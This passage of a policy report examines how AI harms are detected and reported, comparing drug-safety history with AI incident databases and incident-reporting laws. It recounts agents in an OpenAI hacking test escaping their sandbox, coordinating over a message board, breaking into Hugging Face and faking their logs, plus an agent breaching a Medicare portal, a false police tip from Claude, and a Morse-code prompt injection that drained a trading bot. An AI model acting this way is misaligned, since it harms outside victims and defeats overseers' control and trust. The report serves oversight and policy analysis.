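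The toxicity probably came from fenfluramine itself rather than from combining it with phentermine. Of 113 confirmed cases reported to the FDA by the end of September 1997, 18 patients had taken fenfluramine or dexfenfluramine without phentermine, and none had taken phentermine alone. But phentermine made fenfluramine tolerable, so far more people took fenfluramine and stayed on it for longer. Dahl and colleagues found that leakage became more common with longer use. Fenfluramine had been on the American market for over 20 years before anyone noticed the leakage, and its approval for a few weeks' use was poor evidence that people could safely take it for a year.

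Fenfluramine has since returned as a treatment for Dravet syndrome, a severe childhood epilepsy, which the FDA approved in 2020. *Fenfluramine* (Samanta, 2022) describes trials in which children with the syndrome received at most 26 milligrams a day, while the women in the 1997 report had taken maximum doses averaging about 57. A regulator cannot judge a drug's safety without knowing its use, because a drug too dangerous for someone who wants to lose ten pounds may be well worth giving to a child with uncontrolled seizures.

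### Benfluorex stayed on sale for twelve more years

The danger continued after the 1997 withdrawals because benfluorex, a close relative of fenfluramine, remained on sale in Europe. It had been sold since 1976 to treat overweight people with diabetes and to treat abnormal blood fats. The body converts both drugs into norfenfluramine, which is thought to damage heart valves by activating a serotonin receptor called 5-HT2B.

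A case published in 2003 linked benfluorex to heart valve disease, and another followed in 2006. The drug was withdrawn in Italy in 2004 and in Spain in 2005, according to *Drug-Induced- or Rheumatic- Valvular Heart Disease in Patients Exposed to Benfluorex?* (Le Ven, Alavi and colleagues, 2016). In France, about 300,000 people a year were still taking it.

The French evidence came from a single hospital in Brest. In *Benfluorex and Unexplained Valvular Heart Disease*, Frachon, Etienne and colleagues (2010) reviewed the records of 682 patients admitted since 2003 with a leaking mitral valve in the heart. They found 27 patients whose leak had no known cause and matched each with two patients whose leak had a known cause. Nurses then asked the patients and their doctors about past medicines, without knowing which group each patient was in.

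Of the 27 patients with unexplained cases, 19 had taken benfluorex, compared with 3 of the 54 others. The odds of having taken it were 19 to 8 among the unexplained cases and 3 to 51 among the others, a ratio of about 40. Adjusting for weight, diabetes and past use of dexfenfluramine reduced the ratio to 17 (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 83). The estimate is imprecise because the study was small, but even a ratio of 3.5 is a large effect. A later cohort study of a million people with diabetes found that benfluorex users had three times the usual risk of hospital admission for a leaking mitral valve.

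France withdrew benfluorex in November 2009, twelve years after fenfluramine's withdrawal. By then researchers understood most of how such drugs damage heart valves, but they had lacked a check on whether benfluorex did the same. Its use for diabetes may have made its relationship to fenfluramine easier to overlook. An AI company could make a similar mistake by blocking a dangerous use in one model without testing its other models for the same weakness.

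### How often off-label use causes harm

Fen-phen is an extreme case, so it is a poor guide to the usual risk. *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events* (Eguale et al., 2016) provides the best general evidence. It followed 46,021 adults at primary care clinics in Quebec, where doctors used an electronic record with fields for the reason for each prescription and the outcome of treatment. These patients received 151,305 new prescriptions from 2005 to 2009, of which 11.8% were off-label. The study counted adverse events that led a patient to stop taking a drug.

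Patients had 19.7 adverse events per 10,000 person-months of off-label use, compared with 12.5 for approved use. After adjustment for differences between patients and drugs, the risk was 44% higher for off-label use (95% confidence interval 30% to 60%). It was 54% higher for off-label uses without strong scientific evidence and 10% higher for those with it, though chance could easily explain the 10% increase. Healio (2015) reported that about 81% of the off-label prescriptions lacked strong evidence.

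The overall rate was 13.2 adverse events per 10,000 person-months, much closer to the rate for approved use than to the higher rate for off-label use. This implies that off-label use made up about a tenth of treatment time and caused roughly one in seven of the adverse events, so most of the harm came from approved uses.

The study probably detects a rash or dizziness better than the kind of heart valve damage fen-phen caused. A patient whose valves leak without symptoms does not stop the drug because of the leak, and the doctor records no adverse event. The comparison could also be biased if doctors are quicker to stop a drug after a patient complains when they prescribed it off-label than when they prescribed it for an approved use.

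Off-label use was not always more harmful than approved use. *Safety of Off-Label Pharmacological Treatment in Pediatric Neuropsychiatric Disorders* found adverse reactions to 13.0% of off-label prescriptions and 13.4% of approved ones at an Italian children's hospital. But the study covered only 230 patients, and children who took two or more off-label drugs had much higher odds of a reaction, perhaps because they were also the sickest.

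Regulators can rarely make this comparison from the reports they receive. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents* examined 20,854 German reports and found that only 3.5% were explicitly marked as off-label. Since off-label prescribing is common in children, many of the other reports probably involved off-label use too. Eguale and colleagues want health records to include the reason for treatment so that researchers can monitor each use separately.

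### Where the parallel with AI fails

A doctor needs years of training and a licence to prescribe a drug, whereas almost anyone can try a new use of an AI model. Licensing did not stop doctors from prescribing fen-phen, and some patients got the drugs over the internet, but it meant that most use went through doctors, whom the FDA could reach by letter.

Prescriptions also leave records. Within months of the first warning, the CDC could estimate how many people had taken the diet drugs, and nurses in Brest could ask family doctors to check their files for a medicine that patients might have forgotten taking. Except with open-weight models, an AI company may have even better records, because people often tell the model what they are trying to do.

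The most important difference between fen-phen and AI misuse is intent. Fen-phen patients wanted to lose weight without harming themselves, and CNN's *Dieters turn their backs on Fen-Phen and Redux* (1997) reported that use fell steeply even before the withdrawal. A warning will not deter a fraudster who uses AI, and may even draw attention to the method. Ruff could also connect the damage to its cause because the injured women came to her hospital and could tell her what they had taken. A fraud victim may not know that the fraudster used an AI model to write the messages.

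## What do AI incident databases record, and what do they miss?

Public AI incident databases collect cases in which someone noticed that AI was involved and published an account. Volunteers and editors find these accounts for the AI Incident Database, while the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses software that scans the news. The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) adds labels to cases from the AI Incident Database.

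### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database is a project of the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative. Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or other public document, and editors decide whether it describes an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played an important part. The editors leave out cases where the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. They do not try to establish that every allegation is true.

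A near harm counts only if something outside the AI system prevented the damage. A case qualifies if a bank employee stops a customer from paying a fraudster who has cloned a relative's voice, but usually not if a robot detects its own fault and shuts down. Editors normally exclude forecasts, laboratory demonstrations, service outages and errors that nobody relied on. They file a study that finds a pattern of harm but no identifiable events as an "issue" rather than an incident. This rule keeps entries specific enough to check, but it would have excluded the rise in heart attacks among rofecoxib users, which was visible only in totals.

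Each source is a "report", and editors group all reports about the same event under one numbered incident, including reports of a later lawsuit or recall. Incidents therefore vary widely in how much harm they cover. Incident 1541 covers one Waymo robotaxi that drove onto light-rail tracks in Phoenix. Incident 1547 covers 13 Waymo robotaxis that entered closed freeway construction zones over five weeks, and Incident 1824 covers a Taiwanese scam ring that allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people.

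The incident numbering on the AI Incident Database home page had reached 1828 by mid-November 2026. Editors added 148 incidents from May to July 2026, compared with 109 in the previous three months. The database's growth depends partly on how much time people can give it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has pointed out that such databases depend on citizens' reports, volunteer data entry and irregular donations.

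### The OECD's automated monitor

The OECD's monitor starts with Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups articles about the same occurrence into an event. About 1,000 events a day concern AI. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models made by OpenAI sort these events. A small model discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. The models then classify each article, and the event gets the most common label. Another model writes a summary and compares it with the ten most similar existing entries to determine whether to merge them. The OECD does not independently verify what the articles say.

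The OECD defines an incident as an event that involves actual harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. The software for the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* applies the definition of a hazard broadly. On December 1, 2026, the monitor listed as hazards a former OpenAI researcher's warning that asset prices might collapse and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre into orbit.

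The monitor then held about 19,533 incidents and hazards, up from OECD's figure of about 18,935 three weeks earlier, a growth of roughly 28 a day. It is more than ten times as large as the AI Incident Database, but its size is a poor measure of how much more harm it has recorded, because it includes hazards and sometimes merges events that have little to do with each other. One entry combined a British test, in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network, with a real breach of Canadian government systems. The Canadian breach also had its own entry. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi AI Failures Lead to Safety Incidents and Regulatory Scrutiny* (2025) combines a robotaxi that drove into a police standoff with robotaxis that failed to stop for school buses. The monitor probably also records some single events more than once, because its software tends to treat articles that appear more than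 four days after an event as a new event.

### MIT's labels

The MIT tracker uses language models to label incidents from the AI Incident Database by type of risk, cause and severity. According to MIT's *How is AI harming us?*, it covers 1,600 incidents. The tracker adds no cases of its own, so a chart from it that agrees with one from the database is not independent confirmation.

The labels also depend a good deal on judgment. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts separately rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was only 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After the researchers revised the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the experts' final, joint ratings at least as well as the experts had first agreed with each other. That is encouraging for a task too large for human reviewers, but the researchers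 revised the instructions using the same ten incidents, and 0.31 is a low standard. I would not read much into small year-to-year changes in severity.

### From event to entry

On November 9, 2026, a driverless bus in Toyooka, Japan, swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a stone wall on the service's first day. No passenger or crew member was injured. The city suspended the service and published a notice. The AI Incident Database lists that notice as Incident 1825 under November 14, apparently the date of entry, which was five days after the crash and after the city had acted.

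The Taiwanese scam, listed on the same date, took much longer to reach the database. The ring began creating dating profiles in 2022, and prosecutors announced 57 indictments on September 2, 73 days before the listing. Most of the four years between the first known activity and the entry therefore passed before there was an indictment to report.

Long delays are common. Of Incidents 1471 to 1592, all added between May and July 2026, 47 have an event date before 2026, so they entered the database at least four months after the event. One is a wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that some of the new entries came from working through older reporting. This improves the historical record, but a company watching for new dangers would learn of these cases late. The OECD's software is faster because it runs daily on events that are one to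 four days old, but it too can detect an event only after somebody publishes a story.

The delay between an AI incident and the first report of it varies a lot by type of harm. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a mean delay of 170 days for self-driving cars in the AI Incident Database. The curve fitted to those delays implies a median of about 17 days, so a few very late reports seem to account for much of the mean. For deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI, the median since 2021 was one day. The true delay may be longer, because editors who cannot establish when something happened may use the date of the first public report, which makes the delay look like zero.

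### A test against mandatory crash reports

Abraham and colleagues wanted to know whether the AI Incident Database can show that a danger is growing, stable or under control. They adapted an approach from public health, where officials often have to judge the stage of an epidemic from incomplete case counts, and defined six phases:

1. No evidenced occurrence: nobody has recorded an incident.
2. Rare occurrence: incidents are sporadic.
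3. Rapid expansion: incidents grow faster than use, without effective controls.
4. Endemic and unmitigated: incidents remain common.
5. Endemic and mitigated: incidents continue, but less often and with less severe effects.
6. Rare and mitigated: controls keep incidents infrequent and mild.

A set of rules assigned each month to a phase based on how far incidents were above or below their usual level and whether they had been rising.

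Self-driving cars offered a rare chance to check the result. Companies that test them on California's public roads must report collisions to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days, and must also report how many miles the cars drive. These records do not depend on whether a journalist finds a crash interesting. Abraham and colleagues applied the same rules to the DMV's collisions and to the database's incidents, and compared the phases over 85 months. (The paper dates this period from January 2019 to February 2025, which is only 74 months, so one of the two figures must be wrong.)

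The phases matched in 15.3% of months. Some matches would occur by luck. If one source put 20% of months in a certain phase and the other put 30% there, they would coincide on that phase in about 6% of months even if they were unrelated. Adding up such coincidences over all the phases gave an expected agreement of 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the two sources achieved:

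κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The kappa here was 0.062, so the phase inferred from the database matched the phase in the DMV data only slightly more often than expected by chance.

The comparison method caused part of this failure. The database had no incident in 46 of the 85 months, and the rules put all of those months in the first phase. California had at least one reported collision every month, so the DMV data could not match the database in any of those 46 months. But agreement was also poor in the other 39 months, when the phases matched 13 times and chance would have produced about 8 matches. The two sources also cover somewhat different events, since the database's series includes crashes of Teslas under human supervision.

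The database and the DMV data matched little better in other comparisons. The database never recorded more than 4 incidents in a month, while the DMV recorded up to 22 collisions, and the correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.12. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for late reporting did not produce a significant correlation. An algorithm that looks for lasting changes in a series found three in the database and five in the DMV data, and only two of them coincided.

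Abraham and colleagues then read the entries themselves, using what they knew about the industry. They left out Teslas, concentrated on California and looked for signs that a company had started or stopped operating there. They picked out Waymo's first recorded incident in February 2016, a June 2022 crash that marked the arrival of its competitor Cruise, and the October 2023 crash that led Cruise to leave the market. They conclude that this reading recovered important boundaries that the statistics had missed, and describe the framework's contribution as "structuring expert judgment, not replacing it".

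I think the conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. No independent panel read the entries, and the researchers already knew what had happened to Cruise. The nearest changes the algorithm found in the DMV data were in December 2021 and August 2023, so the dates match only loosely. As with rofecoxib, the important events are much easier to pick out afterwards. A better test would be to give experts only the entries up to a certain month and ask them what phase the danger was in that month.

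### The change in deepfakes

No authority counts deepfakes, so Abraham and colleagues had no benchmark for the 296 deepfake incidents they studied, which ran from March 2017 to September 2025. They estimated how available deepfake tools were from the "stars", or bookmarks, that users of the code-sharing site GitHub had given to eight deepfake projects, with each star losing half its weight every 24 months. They measured public attention by Google searches for "deepfake". They then used a statistical model to estimate the expected number of incidents each month from these two factors, and looked for lasting changes in the difference between the actual and expected numbers.

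They found that deepfakes moved into a new phase once, in March 2022. The algorithm detected another change, but the level was low both before and after it. For the remaining 43 months, the adjusted level stayed modestly above the baseline, by about 0.43 standard deviations, and did not return to its earlier range. The unadjusted count did not surge until 2023, so the adjustment might have given about a year's warning if somebody had been running the analysis at the time.

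The finding held under different model settings, such as halving the weight of old stars every 6 or 12 months instead of every 24. Abraham and colleagues consider it reliable enough to inform a diagnosis. But a stable result can still be wrong if every version of the model shares the same bias. GitHub stars show which tools interest programmers, and may be a poor guide to how many people use a commercial face-swapping app. A similar method had performed poorly on self-driving cars, where its results could be checked.

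### Why a count is not a rate

The number of entries depends on three quantities:

entries = exposure × harm rate × share of harms that reach the database

A database supplies only the number on the left. Here is an invented example of how misleading it can be on its own.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Harms per 10,000 users | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total harms | 100 | 150 |
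| Share that reaches the database | 10% | 20% |
| Entries | 10 | 30 |

The number of entries tripled even though the risk to each user halved. Total harm also rose, which matters to the public, but by only 50%.

The apparent trend in self-driving incidents depends on whether they are adjusted for miles driven. The number of incidents in the database stayed flat, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall, though that decline could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). Chatbots and image generators have no public equivalent of the DMV's mileage reports, so nobody outside the companies can calculate a similar rate for them.

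Popular charts of AI incidents are hard to interpret because the databases don't record how much people use AI. Time magazine reported that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and noted that growing media attention explains part of the rise. An OECD analysis found that incidents were increasing in number but stable as a share of all AI-related events in the news. That share accounts for the growth in AI news, but it doesn't measure the rate of harm per user. Totals for past years also change when editors add old cases, as Our World in Data notes alongside its chart *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*.

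An editor's choice of where to search can make incidents seem concentrated in one place. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed some manipulated election videos there and then worked backwards through the local press. Atherton warns against treating these incidents as a measure of how often such harms occur in Kosovo. Many countries where nobody has looked may have similar numbers of cases.

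News coverage also favours harms in which the AI is easy to recognise. Around half of the incidents in the MIT tracker involve systems that generate video, voices or images. A fake video of a president is public, and the president's office has a strong reason to expose it. Victims are much less likely to recognise a fraudulent email written with a chatbot or a slight bias in hiring software. A person who gradually becomes dependent on a chatbot, or who follows its bad medical advice and recovers slowly, may never tell a journalist. Such cases may surface later through a lawsuit or a study, but a low count until then does not mean they are rare.

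### What an entry can do

One well-documented case is enough to show that a kind of harm exists. In January 2026, scammers reportedly sent a couple in St. Petersburg, Florida, an AI-generated image of their missing puppy and asked for money to pay a vet. In April, a family in Deltona, Florida, reported nearly the same scam. Testers would be unlikely to think of this before release. Two cases are too few to show how common the scam is, but they are enough for a company to check whether its image generator would help with it.

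Entries also provide precedents for people who build or test AI systems. In May 2026, somebody reportedly used a message in Morse code to make a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok transfer $200,000 in digital tokens. A developer planning to let a model handle money can add Morse code to the model's tests. The database's editors link similar incidents, so the developer can find other examples. They also store the full, unaltered text of each source, so the evidence can remain available if the original web page disappears.

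The effect on public debate can be quick. In February 2026, a post on the database's blog called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, according to Abraham and colleagues, a Guardian headline described deepfake fraud as happening on an industrial scale and attributed this to a "study". They take the episode as a sign that such judgments are in high demand and need to be made carefully.

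Changes to products or rules are harder to trace to a database entry. The AI Incident Database records that Waymo restricted its freeway service and recalled 3,871 driving systems after its cars entered construction zones. But Waymo knew where its cars had been, and the entry contains no evidence that the database contributed to the recall.

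## How soon do companies report serious AI incidents, and what does the law require?

An AI company can often find a failure in its own logs long before anyone publishes an account that a public incident database could record. Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require the largest developers to report certain serious incidents to an authority, in most cases within 2 to 15 days. These laws don't cover most ordinary misuse, and the deadlines start only when the company finds out what happened. In three documented cases from 2026, the AI company told the affected organisations between 11 days and several months after the event.

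### What companies must report

California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to developers of "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that they must report:

- Someone gains access to, changes or steals the model's parameters, and this results in death or bodily injury.
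- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human supervision; or evade the control of its developer or user.

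New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists the same risks for both laws as for California's SB 53. According to IAPP's *The new frontier*, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendment, which became law the following March, brought the act into line with SB 53.

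The European rules start at a much lower level of harm. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI explains how developers of the most capable models can comply with the EU AI Act. Companies that sign it must report even a single death. They must also report serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; and serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed. Meta has not, so it must show another way that it complies with the Act.

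Article 73 of the AI Act creates a separate reporting duty for makers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It covers similar harms but does not yet help anyone discover them, because an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

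### Most misuse by users is not reportable

The three American laws require developers to report a user's misuse mainly if it helps to create a weapon of mass destruction, and apparently only once the weapon has done harm. If police stopped the attack in time, the developer would probably have nothing to report. The laws also exclude information that the user could have found elsewhere in much the same form.

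California's law leaves out much of the fraud that AI helps people commit. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) mentions a $25.6 million scam that general-purpose AI helped to commit. The loss would have to be about 39 times larger to reach the law's threshold for property damage. Even then, the law covers theft only if the model acts without meaningful human supervision, which excludes a fraudster who uses a chatbot to write messages, because the fraudster is supervising it.

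The EU code could require a company to report a death that a user causes with its model's help, because the code sets no minimum number of victims and does not require the model to be the sole cause. But the company would have to learn of the death and connect it to the model. Chinese rules apply more directly to everyday use. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI in China have had to report illegal content to the government and give users a way to report problems.

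### When the clock starts

| Law | Deadline for the first report | Who receives it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours from a determination, or a reasonable belief, that an incident has occurred | An office within the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
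| EU code of practice | From learning of the model's involvement: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | European AI Office |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | From learning of the incident: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most other serious harm | National market surveillance authorities |

In all three states, a company that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

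California's reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, but a large company can have evidence of an incident for weeks before anyone recognises what it means. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) tries to address this by starting its 72-hour deadline at a determination that an incident has occurred, or when the developer learns enough to support a reasonable belief that one has. This makes it harder to postpone the deadline by delaying that determination. However, the act does not specify which starting point applies if the two are weeks apart.

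These deadlines run from when a company discovers an incident, so they don't shorten the time before discovery. Replacing California's 15 days with New York's 72 hours can speed up a report by at most 12 days, however long the company took to notice the problem. A company that looks less carefully also finds fewer incidents that it must report. The crash reports that California requires from self-driving car companies work better in this respect, because a collision is hard to overlook.

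The public will learn little from the incident reports themselves. California exempts them from its public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised totals. New York will do the same from 2028. Illinois will require large developers to publish a redacted audit report every year from 2028, but METR points out that the auditors will check whether a company followed the required procedures, not whether its models are safe. The EU code does not require companies to publish their incident reports.

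This secrecy makes it hard to tell whether the duty works. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, told a hearing in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. If companies have filed no reports, outsiders cannot tell whether no incident qualified or companies failed to report those that did.

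### Three delays from 2026

The best-documented delays of 2026 concern AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own by running code or using websites. In all three cases below, the agents belonged to the companies themselves, so the cases don't show users devising a dangerous use. They are useful because the dates are known. A company should also find it easier to notice what its own agents do than what a customer does with a model's answers.

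In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government was not told until September, at least 63 days later, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A 72-hour deadline could have brought the notification forward by about two months if OpenAI knew about the breach in June, but would have made almost no difference if it found out only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

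In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little damage. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A legal deadline would have shortened only the time between detection and reporting.

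The dates are much more precise for the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. It gave them exercises in which they had to exploit a flaw in a piece of software, and it meant to keep them off the internet. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises. Agents that got stuck found a way onto the internet, exchanged discoveries on an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives this sequence:

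| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI's security team opens an investigation and closes some of the gaps |
| July 10–13 | Agents use exposed passwords and software flaws to break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publicly discloses the attack |
| July 19 | A security alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity |
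| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI notifies Hugging Face and publicly discloses its role |

Fortune (2026) dates the start of the attack to July 9, when an agent took over an application on another company's platform. Counting from July 10, OpenAI took ten days to discover that its agents were responsible and one more day to tell the victim. That one day is well within the 72 hours that New York will allow and the 15 days that California allows. KQED reported that Hugging Face had meanwhile detected the intrusion and shut it down without OpenAI's help.

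OpenAI could have gained much more time by responding faster before the attack than after it. The company saw the first signs about six weeks before agents reached Hugging Face, but the leaders who handled the July 5 investigation did not know about the message board or understand its importance. No legal reporting deadline applied during those weeks, because agents exchanging notes and getting onto the internet had not yet caused the kind of harm that the laws cover.

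### Why California's law did not apply

Even the break-in did not have to be reported in California. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that it "did not meet the threshold". Mission Local reported that later disclosures did not qualify either, including one about agents that had hijacked a German website in May.

This is easy to understand for most of the law's four categories, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The category for deception is less clear. METR and Redwood Research, another research group, found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The law excludes deception only in evaluations designed to elicit it, and OpenAI had designed this one to test hacking. A lawyer could therefore argue that the exclusion did not apply, but would still have to show that the deception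 revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The EU code comes closer to covering such an event, since a serious cybersecurity breach is reportable even if nobody is hurt. But the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research before they go on the market. The model mainly responsible for the break-in was an internal research model, although agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

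Arnold and Llerena, writing for Lawfare, see the case as evidence that AI companies need stronger duties to share information. OpenAI also asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, and Fortune reported that the company wants the rules to go beyond reporting. Responding to criticism, the Office of Emergency Services said the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That limit is reasonable, but an AI system breaking into another company without human instruction is hardly a routine cybersecurity incident.

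### Require a few reports and invite many

In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) give the most developed proposal for a better reporting system. They reviewed 21 studies of American reporting systems and compared the design of 11 systems in medicine, transport, digital security and AI. They recommend that the law require developers to report a small, clearly defined set of severe events, and that customers, users and others be able to report anything else voluntarily.

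Gailmard and colleagues start from the fact that developers know far more than regulators about how their models fail, and may have good reasons not to share it. A legal duty to report overcomes that reluctance for the worst events. But if the duty is too broad or vague, companies will send many trivial or inconsistent reports, and officials may miss the serious ones. The researchers would therefore start with a narrow duty and widen it as evidence accumulates. California did this with its data breach law, which legislators amended several times to cover new kinds of sensitive data, such as biometric identifiers.

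Gailmard and colleagues would begin with safety-critical failures, emergent malicious behaviour and security breaches that pose a clear public or systemic risk, which would probably include the Hugging Face break-in. SB 53 is also narrow, but it defines most reportable incidents by the damage they have done, so California learns little from near misses. Aviation authorities collect near misses because the same fault can cause a crash the next time. A legislature could keep the duty narrow and still cover near misses by listing particular kinds of failure, such as an agent gaining unauthorised access to an outside system.

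The voluntary part of the proposal is mostly missing from California's system. Members of the public can file confidential reports through the portal on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. But the portal is for critical safety incidents, which few people will ever witness, so someone who has lost their savings to an AI-assisted scam has no obvious reason to use it. Officials must review reports from developers, but they don't have to review those from the public.

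Voluntary reports could add a lot, because different people see different parts of an incident. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7%. In the median study of drug reactions, only 6% reached the official system. The reporting rate for AI misuse will probably be closer to the drug figure, since AI's part in a harm is much harder to notice than a bird strike. Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest clear criteria and easy-to-use portals for reporting.

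### Would the reports overwhelm regulators?

Inviting many people to report AI incidents could bring in more reports than regulators can read. AI regulators have few staff, and the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of only $10 million in 2024. But the FDA has handled millions of reports a year, because they follow a common format and software can search them for patterns. An AI regulator could handle voluntary reports the same way, without having to investigate each one.

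A stronger objection to a broad compulsory duty is that it could produce too many reports. If companies had to report every harmful conversation, they would have a reason to send in anything doubtful to avoid a fine. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, treats how to sort incident information as one of the main choices California has to make now. It also urges the state to guard against the opposite risk of receiving too little information about serious incidents.

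Gailmard and colleagues note that sorting reports by importance also requires usage figures. They recognise another drawback of their approach, which is that a regulator concentrating on a few severe events may devote its limited resources to speculative harms and give less attention to common ones, such as bias.

### Would companies incriminate themselves?

A company that reports an incident may provide evidence to a regulator or to people who want to sue it. Gailmard and colleagues propose a "safe harbour", under which companies that report promptly and openly would escape punishment unless they had been wilfully negligent or committed misconduct. They model it on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). That system keeps reports confidential and protects those who file them from FAA penalties such as the suspension of a pilot's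 certificate.

Wei and Heim examined nine safety-critical industries and found that few reporting systems both encourage candour and hold companies responsible, because the threat of fines discourages voluntary reports. They suggest separate systems, one for learning and another in which citizens' complaints can lead to an audit. Separate systems seem better suited to AI companies than a general safe harbour. A company could profit from a risky practice and use prompt reports to avoid the consequences, whereas a pilot has little to gain from repeating a reported mistake. SB 53 instead penalises failure to report, with fines of up to $1 million for large developers.

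OpenAI's experience shows why a company might hesitate to publish details of an incident. In August, OpenAI published a detailed account of the Hugging Face break-in, and in November California sued the company, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Silence might not have protected OpenAI, since Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack, but other companies may conclude that publishing less is safer.

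OpenAI's openness also had limits. METR and Redwood Research agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively the company had responded. Their inquiry covered only June 26 to July 13, which left out the first signs in late May and the week in which OpenAI discovered its role. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI told Mission Local that what OpenAI knew and when remains an open question.

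A legal duty to report can require a company to answer that question. The duty should allow for corrections, because early accounts are often wrong. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, by Dubach, describes how Hugging Face expanded its first notice 11 days later and then corrected it again. The EU code requires an update at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution, including the causes and the chain of events. California allows developers to amend a report but does not require it. The state's reporting form must include the date of the incident but need not include the date of discovery, so officials may be unable to tell how long the company took to notice it.

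## What do bug bounties find?

A bug bounty pays outsiders to report weaknesses, so it can reveal a danger before any law requires a report. Bounties have uncovered a serious security flaw at OpenAI and, at Anthropic, a universal jailbreak, which is a single technique that makes a model answer a whole class of forbidden requests. But bounties show only that a safeguard can fail, not whether anyone is using the model dangerously, and many dangerous uses don't require a safeguard to fail.

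### From report to repair

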